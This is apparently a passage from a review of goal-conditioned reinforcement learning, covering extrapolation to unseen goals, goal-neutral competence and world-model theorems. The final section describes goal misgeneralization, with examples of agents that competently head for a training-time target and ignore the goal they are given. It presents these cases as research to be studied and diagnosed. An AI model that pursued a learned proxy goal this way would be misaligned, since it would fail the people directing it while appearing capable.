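Schaul and colleagues ran an early test of extrapolation in their four-room grid world. They trained a UVFA on the correct values for goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. Policy quality was 24% ± 8%, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is optimal. This measure penalizes slow routes, and they describe the policy as likely to reach the test goals.

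The test was easier because the UVFA had already been trained on the fourth room's cells as states, on the way to goals in other rooms. Its state and goal networks also shared features, so what it had learned about those cells as states carried over when they became goals. A robot that had never seen the fourth room would have had neither advantage.

### A simple rule that most methods miss

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agents extrapolate to new goals when they learn only from a fixed dataset of recorded experience. The networks were small, with three layers of 256 units, so the scores may not reflect what current agents can do.

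In the simplest test, a point moves across a plane by up to one unit per step in each dimension. The agent receives its own coordinates and those of the goal, and the best policy is to move straight toward the goal. Most of the recorded trips go to goals on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals are spread around that whole circle and a second circle of radius 20. The table shows the percentage of goals reached.

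| Method | 10 clean trips, radius 10 | 10 clean trips, radius 20 | 50 noisy trips, radius 10 | 50 noisy trips, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 67 | 45 | 57 | 10 |
| GCSL | 72 | 3 | 98 | 33 |
| DDPG with HER | 0 | 0 | 60 | 16 |
| CQL with HER | 39 | 1 | 84 | 75 |
| GOAT | 86 | 48 | 100 | 92 |

An agent that reached every training goal and nothing else would score about 50% at radius 10 and 0% at radius 20. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions with their original goals, scored higher than that when the trips came from an expert. When the trips were noisy, it also copied the noise. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. With clean trips, the CQL agent stayed in the upper half of the plane.

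GOAT, which Yang and colleagues designed, had the best overall results. It did better with 50 noisy trips than with 10 clean ones, probably because the noisy trips covered more of the plane. No method fully learned the rule from 10 clean trips.

### Success on robot tasks

The main benchmark uses a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. For the arm, Yang and colleagues recorded a trained agent with random variation added to its actions, and kept only the trajectories that stayed in one region, such as the right half of the table. Nine of the 26 tasks have starts and goals within the training range. The other 17 put the start, the goal or both outside it.

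GOAT is a weighted form of GCSL, the method that imitates relabeled attempts. It gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, meaning they lead to better results than the policy's usual action in that state. With the paper's settings, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5. For most tasks, GOAT also cuts the weight of the worst 80% of actions to a twentieth. It trains five value networks from different random starting points and gives more weight to examples on which their estimates differ, since a large difference usually means similar data are scarce.

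Because GOAT adds these steps to behavior cloning one at a time, the average success rates show what each step contributes:

| Method | In the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG with HER | 44.6% | 23.7% |
| CQL with HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| Behavior cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| + relabeled goals (GCSL) | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| + more weight on high-advantage actions | 88.5% | 53.1% |
| + much less weight on the worst actions | 88.1% | 62.1% |
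| + five value networks and disagreement weights (GOAT) | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| + a stronger penalty for overestimated values (full GOAT) | 91.2% | 70.9% |

Every method succeeds less often on goals outside the training range. Behavior cloning keeps about a third of its in-range success rate, and full GOAT keeps about three-quarters. The comparison somewhat favors GOAT because Yang and colleagues tuned two of its settings separately for each group of tasks. They acknowledge that the best setting for the disagreement weights varied from task to task.

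Performance within the training range is a poor predictor of performance outside it. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's action values Q(s, a, g) with state values V(s, g), average performance fell by 2.5 points within the range and by 16.5 points outside it.

In four of the 17 tasks, only the object's starting position is new, and full GOAT averaged 80%. In the other 13, the goal itself is outside the training range, and full GOAT averaged 68%. This comparison is rough because the two groups involve different skills.

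### Where extrapolation fails most

The averages hide large differences between skills. These are full GOAT's success rates on six of the changes:

| Change of goal | In the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to the left instead of the right | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Carry a box from right to left | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| Push a box from right to left | 96.2% | 75.6% |
| Slide a puck from right to left | 82.0% | 45.1% |
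| Lift a box higher | 99.3% | 78.3% |
| Slide a puck farther | 77.4% | 25.1% |

In each of the first four rows, the goal moves from the right side to the left, and the loss grows as the skill depends more on contact. Moving the gripper left is the same kind of movement as moving it right. Once the arm holds a box, carrying it is much like moving an empty gripper. Pushing requires the gripper to stay behind the box and keep it on course. In sliding, the arm hits a puck that then travels out of reach, so the arm cannot correct a small error in direction or force.

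Sliding the puck farther probably needs a harder hit than any in the recordings. Lifting a box higher needs arm positions that the recordings may not contain, though the agent can correct itself along the way. Behavior cloning reached the high targets 3% of the time and never reached the distant sliding targets.

Part of the pattern arises because sliding is harder than lifting, since full GOAT does worse at sliding even within the training range. But it keeps only a third of its success when the puck has to go farther than in training, compared with about four-fifths when the box has to go higher.

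### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues support GOAT with two theorems. The first limits how much return a policy can lose, compared with an ideal expert, on an unfamiliar mix of states and goals:

loss ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × (imitation error + expert gap + shift + sampling error)

Here R is the largest possible reward per step. The imitation error measures how far the policy is from the weighted data it copies, and the expert gap measures how far those data are from ideal behavior. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. The shift is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of state-goal pairs under the training and test distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap.

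With R = 1 and the paper's discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier in front of the parentheses is 2/0.0004, or 5,000. If the training and test pairs don't overlap, the shift adds 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 to the bound. But a policy can never lose more than 50, the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the bound holds but is uninformative. To bring the shift term alone below 50, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of pairs would have to differ by less than half a percentage point.

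When the agent trains with boxes and goals on the right and has to push a box to the left, no test pair appears in training. The bound is consistent with total failure in this case, but full GOAT succeeds 75.6% of the time. The bound would also hold for a lookup table that copied the recordings perfectly but had no basis for choosing an action for a new goal. GOAT's success must therefore depend partly on how its networks generalize, which the bound doesn't account for.

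By the second theorem, when the test distribution is unknown, the worst-case shift term is smallest if the training data are spread evenly over all state-goal pairs. This motivates GOAT's disagreement weights, but weights can only rebalance pairs that exist in the data. The corridor has 100 pairs, and trips within cells 1 to 8 cover 64 of them. If a test uses only the 36 missing pairs, the shift is 2 however the robot weights the other 64.

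The success rates are consistent with this reading. The two steps that favor better actions add 33 points outside the training range, while the five value networks and the disagreement weights together add about 6. The disagreement weights favor examples with distant goals, which is useful because goals outside the range tend to be farther away. When Yang and colleagues instead gave nearby goals more weight in GOAT's predecessor, success fell from 62.1% to 59.5% outside the range and rose slightly within it.

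### Many rules fit the same data

One cause of failure is that training data don't determine what a network does elsewhere. A corridor robot that has trained within cells 1 to 8 could have learned either of these rules:

- Go right if the dock's number is higher than the current cell's, and otherwise go left.
- Do the same, except always go left from cell 8.

Both rules are correct on every training trip, because from cell 8 every other training dock is to the left. If the dock is in cell 10, the first rule still works, but the second makes the robot turn back every time it reaches cell 8. Which rule the robot learns depends on the network's design and training.

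Yang and colleagues used piecewise linear networks, whose outputs follow a straight line far enough from the data. The correct value of a trip from cell 1 is 0.590 for a dock in cell 7 and 0.531 for a dock in cell 8. A straight line through those two values gives 0.413 for cell 10, close to the correct 0.430. In a longer corridor, the same line would give a negative value for a dock in cell 18, where the correct value is 0.185. Extrapolation can therefore work just past the edge of the data and fail farther out.

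In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) tested a standard flow model inside and outside its training range on three small one-dimensional problems, where each input has two equally good answers. A flow model is a network that turns random noise into an answer in small steps, so it can produce either of the two. The mismatch between the model's answers and the correct ones, measured as a share of the distance between the two good answers, was 0.22 within the training range and 0.51 outside it. Samples drawn from the correct answers themselves would give a mismatch of about 0.08 or 0.09.

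A more powerful network can make extrapolation worse. When Jung and colleagues replaced the simpler network in a standard flow policy with a Transformer, the policy's success rate on unseen goals in robot tasks fell from 30% to 20%. Success rates within the training range were between 94% and 99% in the same set of comparisons.

### Overestimated values and pessimism

Agents that learn values from recordings must also estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded in a given state, and some of those estimates are too high by chance. The policy then picks the actions with the most inflated values, and bootstrapping passes the errors back to earlier states. Yang and colleagues blame this for DDPG's failure on the plane, where its agent avoided the recorded actions and took odd routes. With ten trips, it failed even on the upper half of the circle, so the problem can occur with familiar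 goals. But an unfamiliar goal leaves the network with even less evidence about any action.

An agent that can act in its environment will try actions it overrates and see them fail. Yang and colleagues took agents trained only on the right side of the table and trained them further across the whole table, using DDPG with HER. Most learned faster than an agent starting from scratch, and the one first trained with GOAT learned fastest. The one first trained with GCSL learned about as slowly as an agent starting from scratch, probably because GCSL has no value network to transfer.

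Pessimism is the usual remedy when the agent cannot collect more data. CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and MSG, another method in the benchmark, subtracts a penalty proportional to the disagreement among its value networks. Both discourage actions whose values are uncertain, but an agent pursuing an unfamiliar goal has to take such actions. When Yang and colleagues raised MSG's penalty from 5 to 7, average success rose from 68.5% to 69.9% within the training range and fell from 43.1% to 39.4% outside it. On the plane with clean trips, the CQL agent reached no more than 9% of the goals at radius 20 at any penalty setting.

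However, pessimism is not always harmful. On the robot tasks, CQL kept about 68% of its success rate outside the training range, nearly the same share as GOAT's predecessor, and did far better there than DDPG without the penalty. Full GOAT is also mildly pessimistic, penalizing overestimated values more than underestimated ones. It uses those values only to decide which recorded actions to copy, so the pessimism doesn't directly keep the agent away from new goals.

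### Absolute and relative goals

Whether an agent can reach a goal outside the training range also depends on how the goal is represented. If a robot in cell 8 must reach a dock in cell 10, and 10 was never a goal in training, the number 10 is an unfamiliar input. The goal "two cells to the right" is familiar, because the robot has already made that trip from cell 1, cell 2 and so on. Using relative goals assumes that a trip works the same way everywhere, which is false if there is a locked door between cells 8 and 9.

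Relative goals would help less on the plane. If most recorded trips go upward, "ten units down" is as unfamiliar as the absolute position of a goal in the lower half.

Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, tried a relative goal on a simulated arm with a wrist camera. The goal was a mask, a black image with a white box where the target object appeared in the camera's current view. They updated the mask at every step so that it showed where the target was relative to the camera. The agent trained on five objects and then had to grasp three new ones.

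| Goal input | Trained objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| A code number for the object | 13% | 20% |
| A picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| A mask from the simulator | 89% | 90% |

These results concern new objects, and the positions varied only slightly. Unlike the picture, the mask shows where the target is and hides what it looks like, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The test counted a grasp as successful if one side of the gripper touched the object, while training required contact on both sides.

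A person or another system has to produce the mask. When an object detector produced it from a text description, the same kind of agent grasped 82% of new objects that were alone on the table and 67% when there were three objects. The detector sometimes marked the wrong object.

### Separating actions from goals

Another way to help a network extrapolate is to design it so that only rules of a certain form are possible. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, split the value function into a dot product:

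Q(s, a, g) ≈ f(s, a) · φ(s, g)

The first network, f, describes the local effect of an action, and the second, φ, describes how the current state relates to the goal, whereas the goal network in the two-stream UVFA receives only the goal. On the plane, f could output the movement that an action produces and φ the direction from the agent to the goal, so the dot product would be largest for the action that moves most directly toward the goal. Because f learns about movement from every recorded trip, whatever the trip's goal, it should remain accurate for a new goal as long as the states are familiar, but φ still has to extrapolate.

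Hong and colleagues build in the assumption that actions and goals interact only through a short list of products. They report that, on tasks with a simulated arm and a simulated hand, their design learns from less data than a single network and transfers better to out-of-distribution goals. Yang and colleagues point out that these agents could explore for themselves, so overestimated values were less of a danger than they are when agents learn from a fixed dataset.

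### Building in rotation

If an entire scene, including the box and the target, turns by 90 degrees, the correct movement turns by 90 degrees too. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) built this rule into contrastive RL in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the optimal policy has this property whenever rotation leaves the environment's dynamics and rewards unchanged. Their networks store features in groups of eight numbers, one for each 45-degree turn. When the scene turns by 45 degrees, the eight numbers shift by one place in both the state-action embedding and the goal embedding, so the dot product of the two embeddings stays the same. The policy network's horizontal movements turn with the scene, while its vertical movement and gripper action stay the same.

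Tangri and colleagues tested extrapolation on two tasks, pushing a box and picking one up. They trained agents on goals in one quarter of the workspace and tested them on goals across all of it. The rotation-aware agent did better than ordinary contrastive RL, and its results varied less between runs, but both did worse than agents trained on goals from the whole workspace.

Turning the training quarter by 90, 180 and 270 degrees covers the entire workspace, so with perfect symmetry and perfect learning, no test goal would be new to the rotation-aware agent. The remaining loss therefore suggests that the symmetry, the learning or both are imperfect. In practice the symmetry is inexact, since an arm fixed at one side of a table, for instance, can't reach every spot equally easily. Tangri and colleagues describe the rotational symmetry of tabletop tasks as approximate.

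Horizontal rotation also can't turn a low lift into a high one or a short slide into a long one, though it can turn a push to the right into a push to the left. GOAT did worst on longer slides. In a bin task where the goals varied little, ordinary contrastive RL with a distance between embeddings did better than the rotation-aware version.

### Starting from a familiar example

Another approach, transduction, treats an unfamiliar goal as a familiar example plus a familiar change. Suppose a robot has learned to slide a puck to targets 20 to 40 cm away, and each extra 10 cm takes one more unit of force. To reach a new target at 50 cm, the robot starts from a recorded example with a target at 40 cm, called the anchor. The difference between the two targets, called the residual, is 10 cm. The robot has already seen that difference between targets at 20 and 30 cm, so it uses one more unit of force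 than in the anchor.

A model can predict the force as the dot product of two short lists, one computed from the residual and the other from the anchor. Here the lists could be (1, residual/10) and (anchor/10, 1), which give 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5 units. The anchor and the residual are each familiar from training and only their combination is new, as with a missing entry in a low-rank table of values. An anchor of 20 cm would need a residual of 30 cm, which is larger than any difference in training, so the robot should avoid that anchor.

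Earlier versions of this method predict a single action, so if a robot can go around an obstacle on the left or the right, predicting the average sends it into the obstacle. Bilinear Flow Policy (Jung and colleagues, October 2026) applies the dot product inside a flow model, so it can represent both routes. It learns by imitating demonstrations and uses no value function. For a new goal, it selects demonstrations whose goals differ from the new one by amounts similar to those seen in training, then picks a moment from them at a similar stage of the task. A learned score is higher for moments that make the right action easy to predict. In the one-dimensional problems, this design cut the mismatch outside the training range from 0.51 to 0.32, with almost no change within it.

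Jung and colleagues then compared methods on simulated and physical robots. These are the success rates on unseen goals:

| Method | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 30% | 18% |
| Earlier transduction method | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 79% | 50% |

The simulations cover five object-handling tasks in seven settings, with three training runs each. Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded 97% of the time on goals within the training range and 79% of the time on goals outside it. It outperformed a policy with a hand-specified geometric symmetry. The physical tasks were picking up and placing a mug and inserting a pipette to within 2 cm, and half the attempts at unseen goals failed.

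The design still relies on much hand-built structure. Jung and colleagues assume that the anchor and the residual combine through a short list of products, and they use a hand-designed estimate of task progress and a vision network pretrained on other data. Training that network from scratch lowered success on unseen goals from 76% to 45%, and choosing anchors at random lowered it from 81% to 66%. The policy also needs each goal as a compact description, such as an object's target position, and does not yet accept a picture or a sentence.

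These assumptions allow a more useful theorem than the one for GOAT. If the short list of products fits the task and the residuals are familiar, the error on unseen goals is at most a constant times the error in training. The constant depends on the problem, so the theorem doesn't give a success rate, but it suggests two checks that need no trials on new goals.

One check on how a policy will handle goals outside the training range is its error on held-out examples from within that range. Jung and colleagues ranked saved versions of Bilinear Flow Policy by this error, and the worst fifth ranked about 48 percentile points lower on unseen goals than the best fifth. For the standard flow policy, a lower error within the range did not reliably mean a lower error outside it. The other check is how closely the residual for a new goal resembles residuals from training. The policy's errors were larger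 where the resemblance was weak, so an engineer could use this check to identify the goals the robot is most likely to miss.

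## Whether learned competence is neutral between goals

After training on the right side of a table, full GOAT pushed a box to targets on the right in 96% of attempts and to targets on the left in 76%. Its skill evidently depended on which goals it was trained on. An agent with goal-neutral competence would reach every goal in its goal space equally well, allowing for differences in difficulty.

### What "equally well" can mean

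Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 5, and a door in front of cell 10 jams in half of all episodes, so no robot can reach a dock in cell 10 in more than half of episodes. The table gives success rates for three imaginary robots.

| | Dock in cell 3 | Dock in cell 7 | Dock in cell 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Robot A | 80% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
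| Robot B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Robot C | 100% | 60% | 40% | 67% |

Robot B succeeds equally often at every dock, but only because it does half as well as it could at the two easy ones. Equal success is therefore a poor definition of neutrality. A better one uses the share of the achievable success that the agent attains:

c(g) = P(the agent reaches g) / P(the best possible policy reaches g)

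An agent's competence is goal-neutral over a goal space if c(g) is the same for every goal in it. Robot A is neutral because its c is 0.8 at each dock, while Robot C is not, because its values are 1, 0.6 and 0.8. Goals that no policy can reach are excluded, since they give 0/0. The ratio also exaggerates differences on nearly impossible goals. If the best policy succeeds 2% of the time and the agent 1%, c is 0.5, although their success rates differ by only one percentage point.

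Neutrality can also mean that every goal is equally easy to learn, so each needs the same amount of practice to reach a given c(g), such as 0.8. Neutrality in this sense is a property of the learning process, and a neutral process can produce an agent that isn't neutral.

All of this depends on what counts as success. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) distinguish three common criteria: being at the goal at an exact time, reaching it before a deadline, and spending as much time there as possible, with later visits discounted. They prove that these criteria can have different best policies. In their example, an agent can cross a river by jumping, which is quick but usually fails, or by taking a bridge, which is slower. An agent that always takes the bridge has a c of 0 for goals on the far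 bank if the deadline is too short for the crossing, but may have a c of 1 if the deadline is generous. In a deterministic environment, the deadline and discounted-time criteria share a best policy, which is to take the shortest path.

### What the usual measures capture

Researchers often report average success or regret. Regret here is 1 − c(g), the share of achievable success that the agent misses.

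| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Average regret | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Regret on the worst goal | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Highest c minus lowest c | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Robots A and C have the same score on both averages. Regret on the worst goal separates them, but it would also be 0.40 for a neutral robot with a c of 0.6 for every goal. Only the last row measures neutrality directly.

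Modirshanechi and colleagues propose another measure, goal sensitivity, which is how much better an agent does at a goal when told to pursue it than when told to pursue a goal picked at random. It is zero if the agent ignores its goal or if its actions don't affect the outcome, so a low score may reflect the agent or the environment. They prove that under the exact-time criterion goal sensitivity equals average success minus 1/N, where N is the number of states, so it has the same limitation as the average.

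None of these measures says anything about ease of learning, which requires a separate learning curve for each goal.

### Comparing the agent with specialists

Computing c(g) requires the best possible success rate for each goal. In a small grid world, a planning program can calculate this rate. For a robot arm, the natural substitute is the success rate of a specialist, an agent trained with the same learning algorithm on that goal alone.

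The amount of data each specialist receives determines what the comparison measures. Suppose a goal-conditioned agent learns ten goals in a million steps. Training ten specialists for a million steps each would estimate what performance is achievable on each goal. Training them for 100,000 steps each would match the agent's total and show whether learning the goals together helped.

An agent trained on a single goal can be a bad estimate of the best possible performance on that goal. In the robot-arm experiments with hindsight relabeling, agents learned faster with varied goals than with a single one, so the single-goal agent might lose to the goal-conditioned agent at its own goal. Dividing an agent's score by the best result that any agent has achieved on that goal is safer. To test ease of learning, a researcher could give a trained agent and an untrained one the same new goal and count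 the steps each needs to learn it. Schaul and colleagues compared a trained and an untrained network this way in Lava World, but they pooled the results across test goals.

Chance also makes an agent look better at some goals than others. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 80% on each of 50 goals, and a researcher tests each goal 20 times. The lowest of the 50 measured success rates will typically be about 60%, even though the agent is equally good at every goal. Before claiming that an agent is bad at a particular goal, the researcher needs to run a fresh set of trials on it.

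### Three test cases

**A lookup table and a planner.** Suppose one robot has a table with the correct action for every cell, but only for docks in the five even-numbered cells. Another has a model of where each action leads from each cell of the corridor, and searches it for a route. On the five practiced docks both robots have a c of 1, so success rates can't distinguish them, and both are neutral over that goal space. Over all ten docks the planner still has a c of 1, but the table has no entries for half of them. Neutrality is therefore relative to a goal space, and a test on training goals can't show that it extends further. The planner also learns new docks more easily, because each one requires ten more entries in the table but no change to the model.

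If the arm and the table are exactly symmetric, each target on the left is as hard as its mirror image on the right. The best possible success rates are then equal, so a researcher can compare the two sides without training any specialists. GOAT's success rates of 76% on the left and 96% on the right would mean that its c on the left was about 79% of its c on the right. This figure is approximate because real tables are only roughly symmetric. The learning process may still have been neutral, since training goals on the left would presumably have produced an agent that was better on the left.

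A dock behind the jamming door is the simplest example of a goal that is hard for any agent. A robot that reaches it 45% of the time has a c of 0.9, the same as a robot that reaches an ordinary dock 90% of the time. A raw success rate would make the first robot look biased against cell 10.

### From broad competence to a world model

The planner in the first case can reach new goals because it knows how the corridor works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a partial converse, that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody gave it a model.

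They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions without randomness, though it may remember what has happened so far.

The goals are richer than reaching a state. A basic goal specifies certain states or actions and says whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and the number of items in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Competence means that, for every goal of depth n or less,

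P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

Here δ is the failure rate, and the condition says that c never falls below 1 − δ.

The proof extracts the model by asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5 with a probability of 0.8. An experimenter can estimate that number from the robot's choices:

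1. The experimenter sets a goal with ten rounds. In each round the robot goes to cell 4 and steps right, and it scores a hit if it lands in cell 5.
2. The robot can satisfy the goal in two ways. It can begin with a step left and then score at most k hits, or begin with a step right and then score more than k.
3. The experimenter looks only at the first step, which shows which alternative the robot is pursuing, and repeats the question with a higher k until the robot switches from right to left.

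The chance of more than 7 hits is 68%, so at k = 7 an optimal robot steps right. The chance of more than 8 is 38%, so at k = 8 it steps left. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point, 8, and divides by the number of rounds, which gives 7.5/10 = 0.75. With 100 rounds, the switch comes at 80 and the estimate is 0.795. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

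If the robot is imperfect, its switching point is less exact. With a failure rate of 0.4, it is allowed to step right at k = 8, because the 38% chance for that bet is just over 0.6 times the 62% chance for the other. It would then switch at 9, which gives an estimate of 0.85.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true transition probability. Each round adds two items to the goal and the first step adds one, so ten rounds correspond to a depth of 21. For P = 0.8 the limits are:

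| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success must have an accurate model if it does so on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible without contradicting the theorem.

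Short-sighted agents are another exception. If every goal has to be met at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not whether it succeeds 90% of the time or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities cannot be bounded from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

### What the experiments found

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and they trained ten agents for each amount of data. This is the average error of the recovered probabilities:

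| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of data | 10,000 steps of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More data and deeper goals both reduced the error, though it barely fell beyond a setting of 100. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' imperfect knowledge.

At every depth and with every amount of data, the agents failed completely at some goals, with a regret of 1. Their competence was far from neutral and violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model because average regret was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) supports this with a similar theorem that assumes low average regret over a set of test goals instead of a limit on regret for the worst goal.

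The experiment is a weak test of whether ordinary goal-conditioned agents contain world models, because the agents it used were planners that had already learned explicit models. It mainly shows that the procedure can recover a model from behavior alone.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a broadly competent agent's policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that training a network on many goals will produce broad competence. It also isn't evidence that trained agents are neutral between goals, because it assumes something close to neutrality by requiring every c to lie between 1 − δ and 1. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

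Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that, for agents that don't randomize, goals with only two alternatives are enough. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) covers agents that see only part of the state but can restart their episodes.

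But Cifuentes' proof for partial observation assumes there is no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state. The result might be false if slowness were penalized, and many goal-conditioned agents train with such a penalty, a reward of −1 per step.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no imperfect agent can be uniformly good at all goals. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. This is plausible because errors compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each item in a sequence of 100 does about 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence. However, the proof covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, with no memory. If a robot without memory is told to visit cell 3 and then cell 8, it can't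 tell in cell 5 whether it has already been to cell 3. Part of the impossibility may come from this lack of memory.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a transition with a probability of 0.8, a depth of 20 and a failure rate of 5%, their theorem limits the error to about 0.035, compared with 0.13 under the formula from Richens and colleagues. The test suits agents that know some parts of their environment well and others badly, but the algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so the tester must already know it.

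An agent with a single objective needs to know much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that an optimal policy for one reward function provides n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if all possible environments were equally likely beforehand. With ten states and two actions, that is 10 bits, or one per state, while a complete description of the environment would take 180 probabilities. An agent's policy can therefore be optimal for its own goal but contain little information that would help with another.

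### The case for a shared core

The strongest reason to expect learned competence to be neutral between goals is that the dynamics are the same for every goal. This is why all-goals updating and hindsight relabeling work, and it may partly explain why Veeriah and colleagues' network could reach many goals withheld from training.

Training on varied goals also favors general knowledge. An agent can easily memorize ten routes, but the theorem suggests that no policy can handle a wide range of long, multi-step goals without information about the environment's dynamics. An agent with an accurate model of those dynamics and a good planner could reach goals it never practiced.

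### How training goals leave their mark

The knowledge shared across goals is limited by the data. A robot that practices goals on the right rarely visits the left, and an off-policy learner can't learn how boxes behave in places missing from its data. Even in places the agent has visited, its value estimates are most accurate for the goals supplied by relabeling, which are mostly nearby.

Another cause is interference, in which training on one goal makes the agent worse at another. This happens because the goals share the network's weights, so their updates can conflict.

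For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, and two docks lie close together on opposite sides of a wall. The network represents the docks by the similar numbers 1 and 0.9, and multiplies a dock's number by w to get its preference for going right. From where the robot stands, the correct preference is +1 for the first dock and −1 for the second.

| Training data | Best compromise for w | Preference for first dock | Preference for second dock |
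|---|---|---|---|
| First dock only | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Nine examples of the first dock per example of the second | 0.83 | +0.83 | +0.74 |
| Equal numbers of examples | 0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Second dock only | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.00 |

The compromise minimizes the total squared error. When one dock has nine times as many examples as the other, the robot goes the wrong way for the rarer dock, even though the data include the correct answer. When the numbers are equal, it learns almost nothing about either dock. Separate specialists would each get their own dock right.

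Larger networks can represent the two docks more distinctly, which reduces the conflict. This may partly explain why the 64-layer networks of Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues handled maze walls better than the four-layer ones, but shallow networks might fail for other reasons, such as exploring less.

Interference can also occur over time, as when Held and colleagues' agent forgot goals that it had stopped practicing.

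Training a specialist, an agent that learns only one goal, can help to show whether a goal-conditioned agent is weak on that goal because of interference from other goals or because of missing data. The specialist trains on a record of everything the goal-conditioned agent experienced, using the same algorithm and network size. If the specialist succeeds, the data were sufficient and the shared network is the likely problem, so a larger network or more practice on that goal may help. If the specialist also fails, the record probably lacks something the goal requires, and the agent needs to collect new experience.

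## Whether the agent pursues the goal it is given

A goal-conditioned agent that misses its goal may have gotten lost or may have traveled efficiently to somewhere else. These failures have different causes and remedies, but a success rate counts both as misses.

### Two ways to miss a goal

Suppose two robots learn to find a dock in a maze. Each receives the dock's position as its goal input, but in training the dock is always in the top right corner. An engineer then moves the dock to a random place in each of 100 episodes.

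| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the dock | 12 | 12 |
| Went to the top right corner | 2 | 85 |
| Got stuck or wandered until time ran out | 86 | 3 |

Both robots have a success rate of 12%. Robot A can't find its way around. Robot B can, but it heads for the corner whatever its goal input is, so it succeeds only when the dock lies on its route. The engineer can tell them apart by recording where each episode ends. The engineer can also start Robot B from the same cell with several goals and check whether its route changes. Goal sensitivity, the measure Modirshanechi and colleagues proposed, wouldn't separate the robots because it would be low for both.

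Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call Robot A's problem a capability generalization failure and Robot B's goal misgeneralization. Their formal test compares the probability of an agent's path under two assumptions, that the agent was optimizing some reward or that it was following an arbitrary policy with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first assumption.

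Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a small grid world where the state contains the positions of the agent and the goal. The goal-directed explanation had a probability above 99.9% for a policy that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of candidate rewards, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

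Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count an agent as capable if it would need little further training to become good at the task, compared with learning it from scratch. Robot B would qualify if it learned to reach other docks after a few practice episodes.

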